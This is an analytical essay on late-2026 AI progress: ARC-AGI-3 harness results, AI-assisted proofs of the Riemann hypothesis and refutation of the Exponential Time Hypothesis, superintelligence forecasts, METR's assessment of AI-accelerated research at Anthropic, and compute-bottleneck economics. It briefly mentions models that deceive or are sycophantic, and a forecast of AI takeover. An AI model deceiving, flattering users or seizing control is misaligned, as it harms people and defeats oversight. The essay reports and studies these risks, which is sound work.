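| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (early 2025) | 74.2% with tools (Claude Fable 5.2) |

The November figures for the ARC tests come from Mowshowitz's newsletters. The figures for Humanity's Last Exam come from the paper by Phan and colleagues that introduced it and from Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2. That exam mostly tests expert knowledge, and the tools probably account for part of the rise in scores, so its results are weaker evidence about generalisation than the ARC results.

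The two ARC-AGI-3 setups differ in their harness, which The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* defines as the software around a model that controls its tools and memory. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes and loses the rest of its reasoning after each action. The adapted setup keeps that reasoning and summarises the history when it gets too long.

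OpenAI had pressed for the change. The Decoder reported that its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in the official setup, and that the company was puzzled that a model able to solve open mathematical problems did so badly at games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the low score to the lost reasoning. ARC Prize defended its setup as a fair comparison between companies, but now publishes both scores.

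The adapted score is the better test of the sceptics' claim, because keeping a model's earlier reasoning adds no outside information about the game, and human players also remember what they were thinking a move ago. The standard score is more useful for comparing models under identical conditions and for measuring how well they choose what to write down.

GPT-6 Astra also learned the games with surprisingly little practice. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares it with the median person who completed each level, using tests of about 500 members of the public. In the adapted setup, Astra needed fewer actions than that person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected that even a successful AI would need much more exploration than a person, and that this difference would persist.

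Developers may have trained their models on similar games, which would make the models more like Sutskever's student who practises for 10,000 hours. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that companies' training data had come to target the earlier tests. The games also have fixed rules and definite endings, so ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not call the model AGI.

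### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where the zeta function equals zero. The positions of these zeros determine how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size.

The work was a collaboration between Claude and Alpöge, a specialist who contributed a good deal himself. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his announcement, in which he describes choosing two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting and steering Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. Claude then took over much of the technical work, including proposing how many times to repeat a key construction. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," he wrote. He also says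 that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics involved. The timeline in the announcement covers about six weeks and starts from a result that OpenAI had published.

The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Such a check can still mislead people if the code proves a slightly different theorem or the checking software has a fault. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers ruled out both problems within a day:

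1. They confirmed that the formal statement of the hypothesis was right. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it the year before, so nobody had tailored it to this proof.
2. Dozens of people compiled the whole code without errors.
3. Two independent tools compared the theorem at the end of the code with the statement in Mathlib and found them identical.
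4. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with a mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false one.

The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran separate checks on computers at the University of Waterloo and found no errors. On 25 November a group at Anthropic used Claude to shorten the proof to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of its original length. Rubinstein records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all six checkers accepted that version too.

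Mathematicians therefore know that the proof is correct before they properly understand it. The second draft of Rubinstein's guide for human readers is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen intermediate claims that it does not prove. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao had said people prize the problem partly because solving it should require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, writes that the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to tell whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere.

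### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

People contributed less to the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis a month earlier. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Checking every combination takes about 2^n steps. Computer scientists knew faster methods, but the hypothesis held that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Since 1999 researchers had used this assumption to argue that many other problems are hard.

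OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had found an algorithm that beats any such limit. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time for a fixed number of variables per condition as roughly

2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n))).

The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn however small c is. Anthropic's model independently found its own version. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the model produced the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, using 14 million output tokens. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation.

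Both companies formalised their results in Lean. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien examined OpenAI's formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the result, though for a slightly weaker bound. Within days, other researchers posted simpler proofs that people could follow themselves.

The new algorithm has no practical use, because the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. The fraction is still about 0.97 for a million variables, using base-2 logarithms and leaving out the unknown constant. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm simply tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and conditions. No computer could store a larger input. Fortnow points out that the algorithm also does not speed up every problem in the same family. The discovery corrects a belief about what is possible in principle, so it is stronger evidence of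 original reasoning than of economic value.

### What the proofs do to the older objections

These results contradict LeCun's argument about accumulating errors. By his formula, even a model that made an unrecoverable error only once per million tokens would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing 14 million tokens without such an error. Anthropic's model may have split its work among parallel attempts, but more likely it could notice mistakes and abandon bad approaches, which his formula assumes is impossible.

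The two results also answer Sutton's doubt about whether a model has solved a problem or seen it before, because no proof of either existed for a model to copy. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a long draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI, but he said it was far from ready, and Alpöge's proof was already finished when the draft became public.

The results partly support Marcus, since Lean works by explicit rules, but they fit less well with his claim that networks themselves handle rules badly. While playing ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra invented a compact algebraic notation for the state of each game and the moves it planned. It had no tools for running code, which ARC Prize provided only in a separate experiment, so it was working with explicit rules without a separate system to apply them.

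There are also too many proofs to dismiss as luck. In early October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 major open problems. They included a proof of the unique games conjecture, which is central to understanding how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard problems. By the end of November, both OpenAI and Anthropic had also proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP.

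Matrix multiplication, which computers do constantly, illustrates the pace of progress. The number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers grows as a power of n, and in August 2026 the lowest known power was about 2.371. OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 in October and proved in November that no arithmetic method could do better. Bill Gasarch admits in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he had never even thought of a proof that 2.25 was the limit.

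Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received for the October release. This is a useful correction to the headlines, but it does not show that the system is worse than mathematicians, who had not solved those problems either.

Experts have a poor record of predicting what AI will be unable to do. Fortnow wrote in 2022 that machine learning seemed unable to learn simple arithmetic, and that software that could fill the gaps in his proofs was a long way off. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he concedes that he failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself within five years. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, and users of the forecasting site Metaculus still expected a proof around 2035 the week before one appeared.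 Fortnow now believes that P versus NP needs new techniques that AI will not find on its own. He may be right, but similar beliefs about other problems have been wrong several times this year.

### Guessing, and work that no machine can check

The strongest models still give wrong answers to factual questions when they could answer "I don't know". Artificial Analysis measures how often this happens and calls the result the hallucination rate. In November 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In the firm's October tests, it was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

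The rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so GPT-6.2 Astra does not get 59% of all questions wrong. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. With a rate of 59%, the first also gives about 24 wrong answers, so about 28% of its answers are false. With a rate of 4%, the second gives one or two wrong answers, which is under 3% of its total. Someone who cannot check the answers would be much better off with the second model.

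The range from 4% to 59% suggests that guessing depends largely on how companies train their models. A test that counts only correct answers rewards a guess, which might be right, over "I don't know", which earns nothing. Developers can penalise wrong answers, and Google seems to have found an approach that works. Some of the best models do have this weakness, but it is poor evidence that the general method has reached a limit.

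Writing is a harder problem. Mowshowitz (2026) calls AI "remarkably bad" at it in *AI #196*, from the same week he reported the Riemann proof. Mathematicians have also complained that OpenAI's October papers are badly written. Fortnow replies in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) that early human proofs are often just as hard to read, and he thinks Claude explains its results better than OpenAI's model does. These are opinions, and the lack of measurements is part of the difficulty. Lean can check in minutes whether a model's proof is valid, but no software can reliably judge whether a reader will understand the idea.

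The ability to choose a good question is also hard to check. Bernhard Riemann posed the Riemann hypothesis, and computer scientists proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999, so people had already decided what was worth proving or disproving. Anthropic (2026) suggested in February that evaluation would have to move from solving problems to finding which problems to solve. There is no established test of this ability yet, and the recent proofs provide little evidence about it.

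### Learning that lasts

None of these tests measures whether a model can retain what it learns from experience. ARC-AGI-3 comes closest, since the player has to discover the rules of each game. But the model's weights do not change as it plays, and it uses its notes only for that game. A person who played a hundred of these games would probably pick up some general skill.

The comparison between setups does support the optimists' case that memory can replace some of this learning. At its low reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% in the standard setup and 98% in the adapted one, with the same weights, because the adapted setup handled temporary memory better. No published result comes close to testing whether the same approach would work in a job that requires years of experience with one company.

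The objection about diminishing returns is also unsettled. AI has improved quickly, but largely through methods that the pretraining formula does not cover. OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its pretrained models has changed over time, and has called on other companies to do the same. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. If several companies published these figures along with the compute they used, outsiders could check how quickly the returns are falling.

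Results from 2025 and 2026 have barely addressed LeCun's objection about the physical world. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can learn cause and effect by acting, which he and Sutton consider essential, but its simple games behave the same way every time, unlike a physical setting such as a kitchen.

### What counts as a breakthrough?

The sceptics and their opponents can both claim to have won because they mean different things by "breakthrough". The results support at least three interpretations of the claim that AI needs a breakthrough.

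The sceptics were right that larger pretrained models would not be enough. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* records that scores on the first ARC test stayed below 20% for five years, until 2024, while language models grew enormously. Scores then rose with reasoning models and with systems that refined their answers or trained briefly on each puzzle.

A second reading is that reasoning models were the missing breakthrough. Developers already knew about reinforcement learning, but using it to train large language models to reason at length changed what the models could do. On this reading, the sceptics' prediction came true in late 2024, around the time many of them were making it, so it gives no reason to think that AI now needs a second breakthrough.

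Sutton and LeCun make a stronger version of the claim, that superintelligence requires a different kind of system, one that learns continually from experience or plans with a model of the world. Nothing the companies have disclosed suggests that they used such a system for the results above. This version of the claim was therefore wrong about difficult mathematics and unfamiliar puzzles, though it could still be right about other abilities that superintelligence requires.

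I would describe the past two years as a real change in training, followed by rapid scaling of that change and a lot of engineering. This is hard to verify. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup less than two months after OpenAI puzzled over its predecessor's 7.8%, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the rise came from more compute and how much from new methods.

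To be testable, the claim would have to specify in advance which methods count as present ones, what a system must do, and by when. For example, a sceptic could predict that before 2030, no model whose weights stay fixed after release will do a senior engineer's job for a full year as competently as an experienced employee. A company could disprove that by building such a model. Without such terms, sceptics can attribute any success to a breakthrough while optimists attribute it to scaling.

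### From checkable fields to superintelligence

The Riemann proof has sharpened the disagreement about how far AI's success in mathematics will extend to other fields. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long campaigned on the dangers of AI, argues that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. He compares the proof to a private company announcing a huge stock of partly enriched uranium. Williams takes Yudkowsky's prediction seriously but also describes the opposite possibility, in which models solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

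Much depends on what share of intellectual work people can turn into tests. Software is quick to test, but a drug trial takes years and a lot of money. A government that chooses one economic policy never finds out exactly what another would have done. Reinforcement learning gets harder from each of these examples to the next because the feedback is slower, scarcer and less certain.

Superhuman mathematics would not by itself be superintelligence in the strict sense. But the systems that produce it are much less narrow than a chess program, since Claude also writes software, answers medical questions and plays games it has never seen. Some of what a model learns from proofs, such as dropping an approach that isn't working, could plausibly help it in fields where nobody can grade the answer. Models' weak writing in 2026 suggests that this transfer is far from automatic.

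## How soon could superintelligence arrive, and what could speed or slow it?

Predictions about superintelligence are hard to compare because people attach dates to different events. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years and says "I'm updating nearer and nearer", according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. His co-founder Shane Legg uses a lower threshold, "Minimal AGI", which is roughly AI that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can. Legg now gives it a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

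The most detailed recent forecast is *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. It uses two milestones. A company has a "Superhuman AI Researcher" when it would rather do its research with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to superintelligence in the strict sense.

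Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the training of AI from human feedback, has warned of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Grace and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the largest survey of AI researchers, gives much less dramatic forecasts, but its 2,778 respondents answered in late 2023, before reasoning models existed.

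| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What it predicts | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | AGI with the full range of human abilities | 2028–2029 |
| Legg, Google DeepMind | November 2026 | 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" | Before 2028 |
| Zuckerberg, Meta | August 2026 | "Superintelligence beyond human capacity" | Within a few years |
| Altman, OpenAI | September 2024 | Superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days" | About 2030–2035 |
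| Christiano | November 2026 | High risk of an AI takeover | By late 2029 |
| Sutskever, Safe Superintelligence | November 2025 | Systems that learn as people do | 2030–2045 |
| LeCun, AMI Labs | October 2024 | Human-level AI in years, "if not a decade" | By about 2034 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | A Superhuman AI Researcher, more likely than not | During 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | 35–65% chance of AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Before 2028 |
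| Grace and colleagues' survey | Late 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |

Some of these forecasts are compatible even though their dates differ. A model could match a typical person at most mental work in 2027, as Legg expects, yet learn much less efficiently than people, leaving Sutskever's milestone ten years away. Sutskever's and LeCun's forecasts do conflict with the AI Futures Project's, since a system better than top experts at almost everything would presumably have to learn well too.

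Most of the forecasters benefit if others believe them. Hassabis, Zuckerberg and Altman have to justify enormous spending and attract researchers, and a near date helps with both. Sutskever and LeCun run companies that tell investors the leading labs lack something essential, so they benefit from a date that leaves time for an alternative. The AI Futures Project wants a pause in frontier development, and a pause is more urgent if superintelligence is close. Legg's forecast is harder to explain this way, because in 2011, long before the AI boom, he wrote that his mean forecast for human-level AI was 2028.

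### Forecasts that have come due

Elon Musk said in April 2024 that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive the next year, and certainly within two years. It had not arrived by April 2026, when the best models scored under 1% on simple games that ordinary people could work out for themselves.

Sam Altman did better with a narrower prediction in June 2025, when he wrote that 2026 would likely bring systems "that can figure out novel insights". This autumn's proofs in mathematics and computer science appear to go beyond what he predicted.

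The AI Futures Project seems to have underestimated how much AI would speed up AI progress. In August 2026, even under its most aggressive model, the chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November was less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues now believe AI is providing that much of a speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026) recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

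Three cases are too few to prove much, but they fit the record on mathematics, where the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 came years earlier than forecasters had expected. People have tended to predict general superiority over humans too early and particular achievements too late. Anyone who extrapolates from those achievements to superintelligence by 2027 could be predicting it too early, as Musk did.

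Forecasts of automated research have also moved quickly. In August 2025, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* suggested that AI might match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade if trends held. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, described a simple model that put 99% automation of AI research at around 2032, according to METR's *Notes*. By November, the AI Futures Project was predicting 2027. These forecasts come from different people and cover slightly different things, but predicted dates that shift by years within months could easily become later again.

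Zvi Mowshowitz thinks many people have now changed their minds too much, partly because they had changed them too little before. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz (2026) advises readers to prepare both for a chaotic 2027 and for a 2029 in which life looks mostly normal. He adds that a normal 2027 would not discredit everyone who gave an early date, since events should arrive later than a good forecaster's median about half the time. This defense applies better to people who publish probabilities than to executives who only say "soon".

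### How much AI already speeds up AI research

The main reason for the new forecasts is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, a small METR team studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

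The public part of the evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR added other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier progress had been unusually slow or poorly measured.

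METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. The interviews support a role for both AI and other factors. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one researcher who said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI now let them try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

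Outsiders cannot check METR's main conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. Anthropic's public statements had been more modest than its private ones, even though it was about to sell shares to the public and might have wanted to look fast. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while in a private version of the same report it gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

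The more dramatic figures measure the output of individual staff. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In informal polls on the company's chat system in October, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Faster individual work may not speed up research equally, because an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up can still wait weeks for a training run and may then find nothing useful.

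METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". The acceleration so far therefore comes mostly from people working faster with AI. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that these abilities were also getting harder to measure in their study of publicly available models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

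### Could AI supply the missing ideas?

Automated research matters so much because it could bring superintelligence sooner even if sceptics such as Sutton and LeCun are right that it needs new ideas. A company that can run thousands of AI systems doing research day and night may find those ideas much faster than people would alone. If Sutskever's range of 5 to 20 years assumed research at its 2025 pace, tripling that pace would shrink the range to about two to seven years.

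AI can already improve methods when it has a clear target. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues described an Anthropic experiment in which AI agents tried to reduce ten measurable faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But people had already defined each fault and decided how to score it, so the agents could tell when an idea worked.

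Models have done much worse at deciding which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Even the best result is only modest evidence of judgement, because random guessing would score 60% or more on 92 pairs about one time in thirty. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November, two scored near chance and one scored below it.

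The ideas that Sutton and LeCun want may be the hardest kind to judge. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making a finished model run faster, and less with new network designs. A new design may look mediocre until someone has trained a large model with it.

A company could make up for an AI's poor research judgement by using it to test more ideas. If people pick a good idea one time in ten and an AI one time in fifty, the AI can still find more good ideas by running more than five times as many experiments. But each experiment needs chips, so weak judgement makes computing power a more serious limit.

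### The compute bottleneck

Let K be the compute available for experiments and L the amount of research labour, from people and AI together. Set both to 1 at the start, and suppose that the rate of progress is

(0.5/K + 0.5/L)^−1.

If AI multiplies research labour by ten while K stays at 1, the bracket contains 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, and progress is 1.8 times as fast. With unlimited labour the second term disappears, but progress is still only twice as fast because compute limits the research. The gain is larger if labour can replace compute more easily, for example through better-designed experiments. If progress equals √(KL), ten times the labour makes it 3.2 times as fast, and adding more labour can increase its speed without limit.

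Economists describe this difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is 0.5 in the formula above and 1 in the square-root version. When σ is above 1, plenty of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other.

| Research labour | Progress if σ = 0.5 | Progress if σ = 1 | Progress if σ = 2.58 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
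| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 10 | 35 |
| Unlimited | 2 | No limit | No limit |

The figure of 2.58 is one of two estimates by Whitfill and Wu (2025) in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected data on wages, staff numbers and the price of compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies appear to have responded by buying much more compute per researcher, so the two inputs are probably good substitutes.

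But Whitfill and Wu also estimated σ assuming that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, which keep growing. Cheaper chips then do not make the relevant experiments cheaper. On this assumption, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but the result was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless they also get more compute.

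The data cannot settle which assumption is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. If the true ratio was constant, getting it wrong would not affect the results, but variation in it could badly distort them, especially the second.

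No later estimate has resolved the question. Cunningham's team, which includes Whitfill and Wu, calls the pair's findings inconclusive. It suggests that companies could ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Such a survey would be cheap, and even rough answers would be more informative than another analysis of the same 27 observations.

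METR's finding provides an indirect test. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve more than twice as fast for the overall pace to double. At the growth rates Genewein and colleagues give, effective compute normally grows about tenfold a year, so doubling the pace would mean growing a hundredfold. Chips and spending would still supply a factor of about 3.75, so algorithms would have to supply about 27. They normally supply a factor of three a year, so they would have to make three years of progress in one.

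Cotra then assumes the square-root formula, in which progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the research labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she raises her rough estimate to ten times the labour. This is close to the twelvefold speed-up in the staff polls, but the agreement depends on the formula. A threefold acceleration would take only about six times the labour if σ were 2.58, and no amount of labour would achieve it if σ were 0.5.

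METR's result is therefore evidence against the strictest bottleneck, but it is consistent with a slightly looser one. Changing the weights to 0.2 for compute and 0.8 for labour raises the ceiling from 2 to 5. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) similarly thinks the finding counts against the idea that extra researchers barely help, but does not test the more moderate view that compute caps the speed-up at several times today's pace. METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific ones.

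### Would the acceleration sustain itself?

A company that doubles its pace once gets to superintelligence sooner, but it could get there very soon if its improvements keep raising the pace. Researchers call this continuing increase a self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires AI progress to speed up even when the number of people and chips stays the same.

Cunningham and colleagues worked out the condition by following one improvement around the loop:

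1. Better algorithms make models more capable. Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms raises a model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index by about 4.5 points.
2. More capable models make research more productive. How much is the main unknown.
3. More productive research leads to better algorithms. Research effort and efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so the team assumes that twice the effort eventually produces twice the efficiency.

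If each point on the index makes research about 15% more productive, a gain of 4.5 points roughly doubles research productivity, matching the original doubling. Above 15%, the acceleration sustains itself. The team's rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared was 9%. At that rate, the original doubling makes research only about 50% more productive, so each cycle adds less than the one before.

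When the paper appeared in September, before METR's study, the team already thought the return was rising. Davidson concludes from METR's results that each point now adds much more research labour than he had believed. The return may therefore be closer to 15% now, or above it, but nobody has published a new estimate.

Another calculation in the same paper is less optimistic. The team suggests that the return equals the share of research spending used to run AI models, multiplied by a measure of how much a smarter model is worth compared with more copies of the same one. Older studies put that measure at 0.15 to 0.3. Even at 0.3, companies would have to spend over half their research budgets on running models to reach the threshold. They may be moving in that direction. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six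 months.

Work that only people can do could also slow the loop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of progress. Greater efficiency lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that need a person. If people still have to do a tenth of the work, research can go at most ten times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. Running more copies of the same AI would not raise that limit.

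The acceleration might also come in spurts. Suppose training a model has two equally expensive stages, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that stage free, the total cost falls only by half. Some improvements are also limited, since a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. A company could measure a self-sustaining acceleration for a few months and then see it fade.

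Lifland and colleagues used several methods that put the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028. One extends the recent trend in models' research judgement, another uses staff reports of their own productivity, and a third uses Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated. Nearly all the methods rely on recent data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If METR overestimated the acceleration, or if the acceleration fades, most of the dates would move later. The forecasters also wrote that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors.

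Superintelligence in 2027 is possible on this evidence, but only if three uncertain conditions all hold: METR's estimate is about right, the return exceeds the threshold and stays there, and research judgement improves quickly from its poor results on TASTE. A date around 2030 requires much less, because a lab that keeps working at twice its old pace, without speeding up further, would make about six years' worth of progress at the old pace in the next three.

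### Chips, power and money

Companies have to keep buying more chips just to maintain their past rate of progress. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown faster, at about fourfold a year. If both trends continued, the share of the world's new computing power needed for the largest run would grow 1.6-fold a year, or about tenfold in five years.

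Automated research depends on chips for running AI agents, and these have been less scarce. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026), Epoch AI attributes much of the growth to newer chips and expects the growth to slow. A lab that wants to run more AI agents as researchers also has to take computing power from its customers, its experiments or the training of its next model.

Electricity limits the size of a single site. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated the largest operating AI data centre, xAI's Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts. If a company starting from that size wanted four times as much computing power on one site every year, and new chips did 1.5 times as much work per watt each year, the site's power use would have to multiply by about 2.7 a year. It would reach around 18 gigawatts by 2029, the output of 18 large nuclear reactors. Companies can spread training across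 several sites, but they still need the same amount of electricity overall.

Money may run short before electricity does. The four largest cloud companies planned more than $700 billion in capital spending for 2026. If that grew 2.5-fold a year, as spending on the largest training runs has, it would reach about $11 trillion in 2029, more than a third of current annual US GDP. Spending growth will have to slow well before then unless AI makes the economy much larger.

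Growing revenue has helped fund AI development so far. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year, accounted for much of the increase. However, Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investment funds most of the labs' spending. If investors lost confidence, labs would have to cut spending long before they reached any technical limit.

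Slower growth in compute would probably slow algorithmic progress too, because researchers have found many of their improvements by training larger models. Automated research could make up for some of this slowdown, depending on how well labour can replace compute.

Governments or the companies could also decide to slow down. Dario Amodei called for this in September, while METR was studying his company. The AI Futures Project assumes in its forecast dates that nobody will slow down much.

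### When a capability arrives and when it spreads

A lab could build a superintelligent system years before most people noticed much difference in their work. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take automated AI research seriously, but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones.

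Businesses have so far changed slowly, as they predict. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. They may not notice what their employees do with AI, but these effects are tiny compared with a doubling in the pace of AI development.

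Part of the delay arises because models that pass a test can't always do the job. METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 study in which maintainers of real software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests. Models have improved since, but each organisation still has to find out which work it can trust them with and decide who is responsible when they fail.

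Cunningham and colleagues argue that effects could also lag because the self-improvement loop needs only the abilities that improve algorithms. AI could become superhuman at AI research and mathematics while improving much more slowly at nursing, management or law. This would look like an intelligence explosion on a benchmark of research skills, but it would not meet the strict definition of superintelligence unless the gains spread to other kinds of work.

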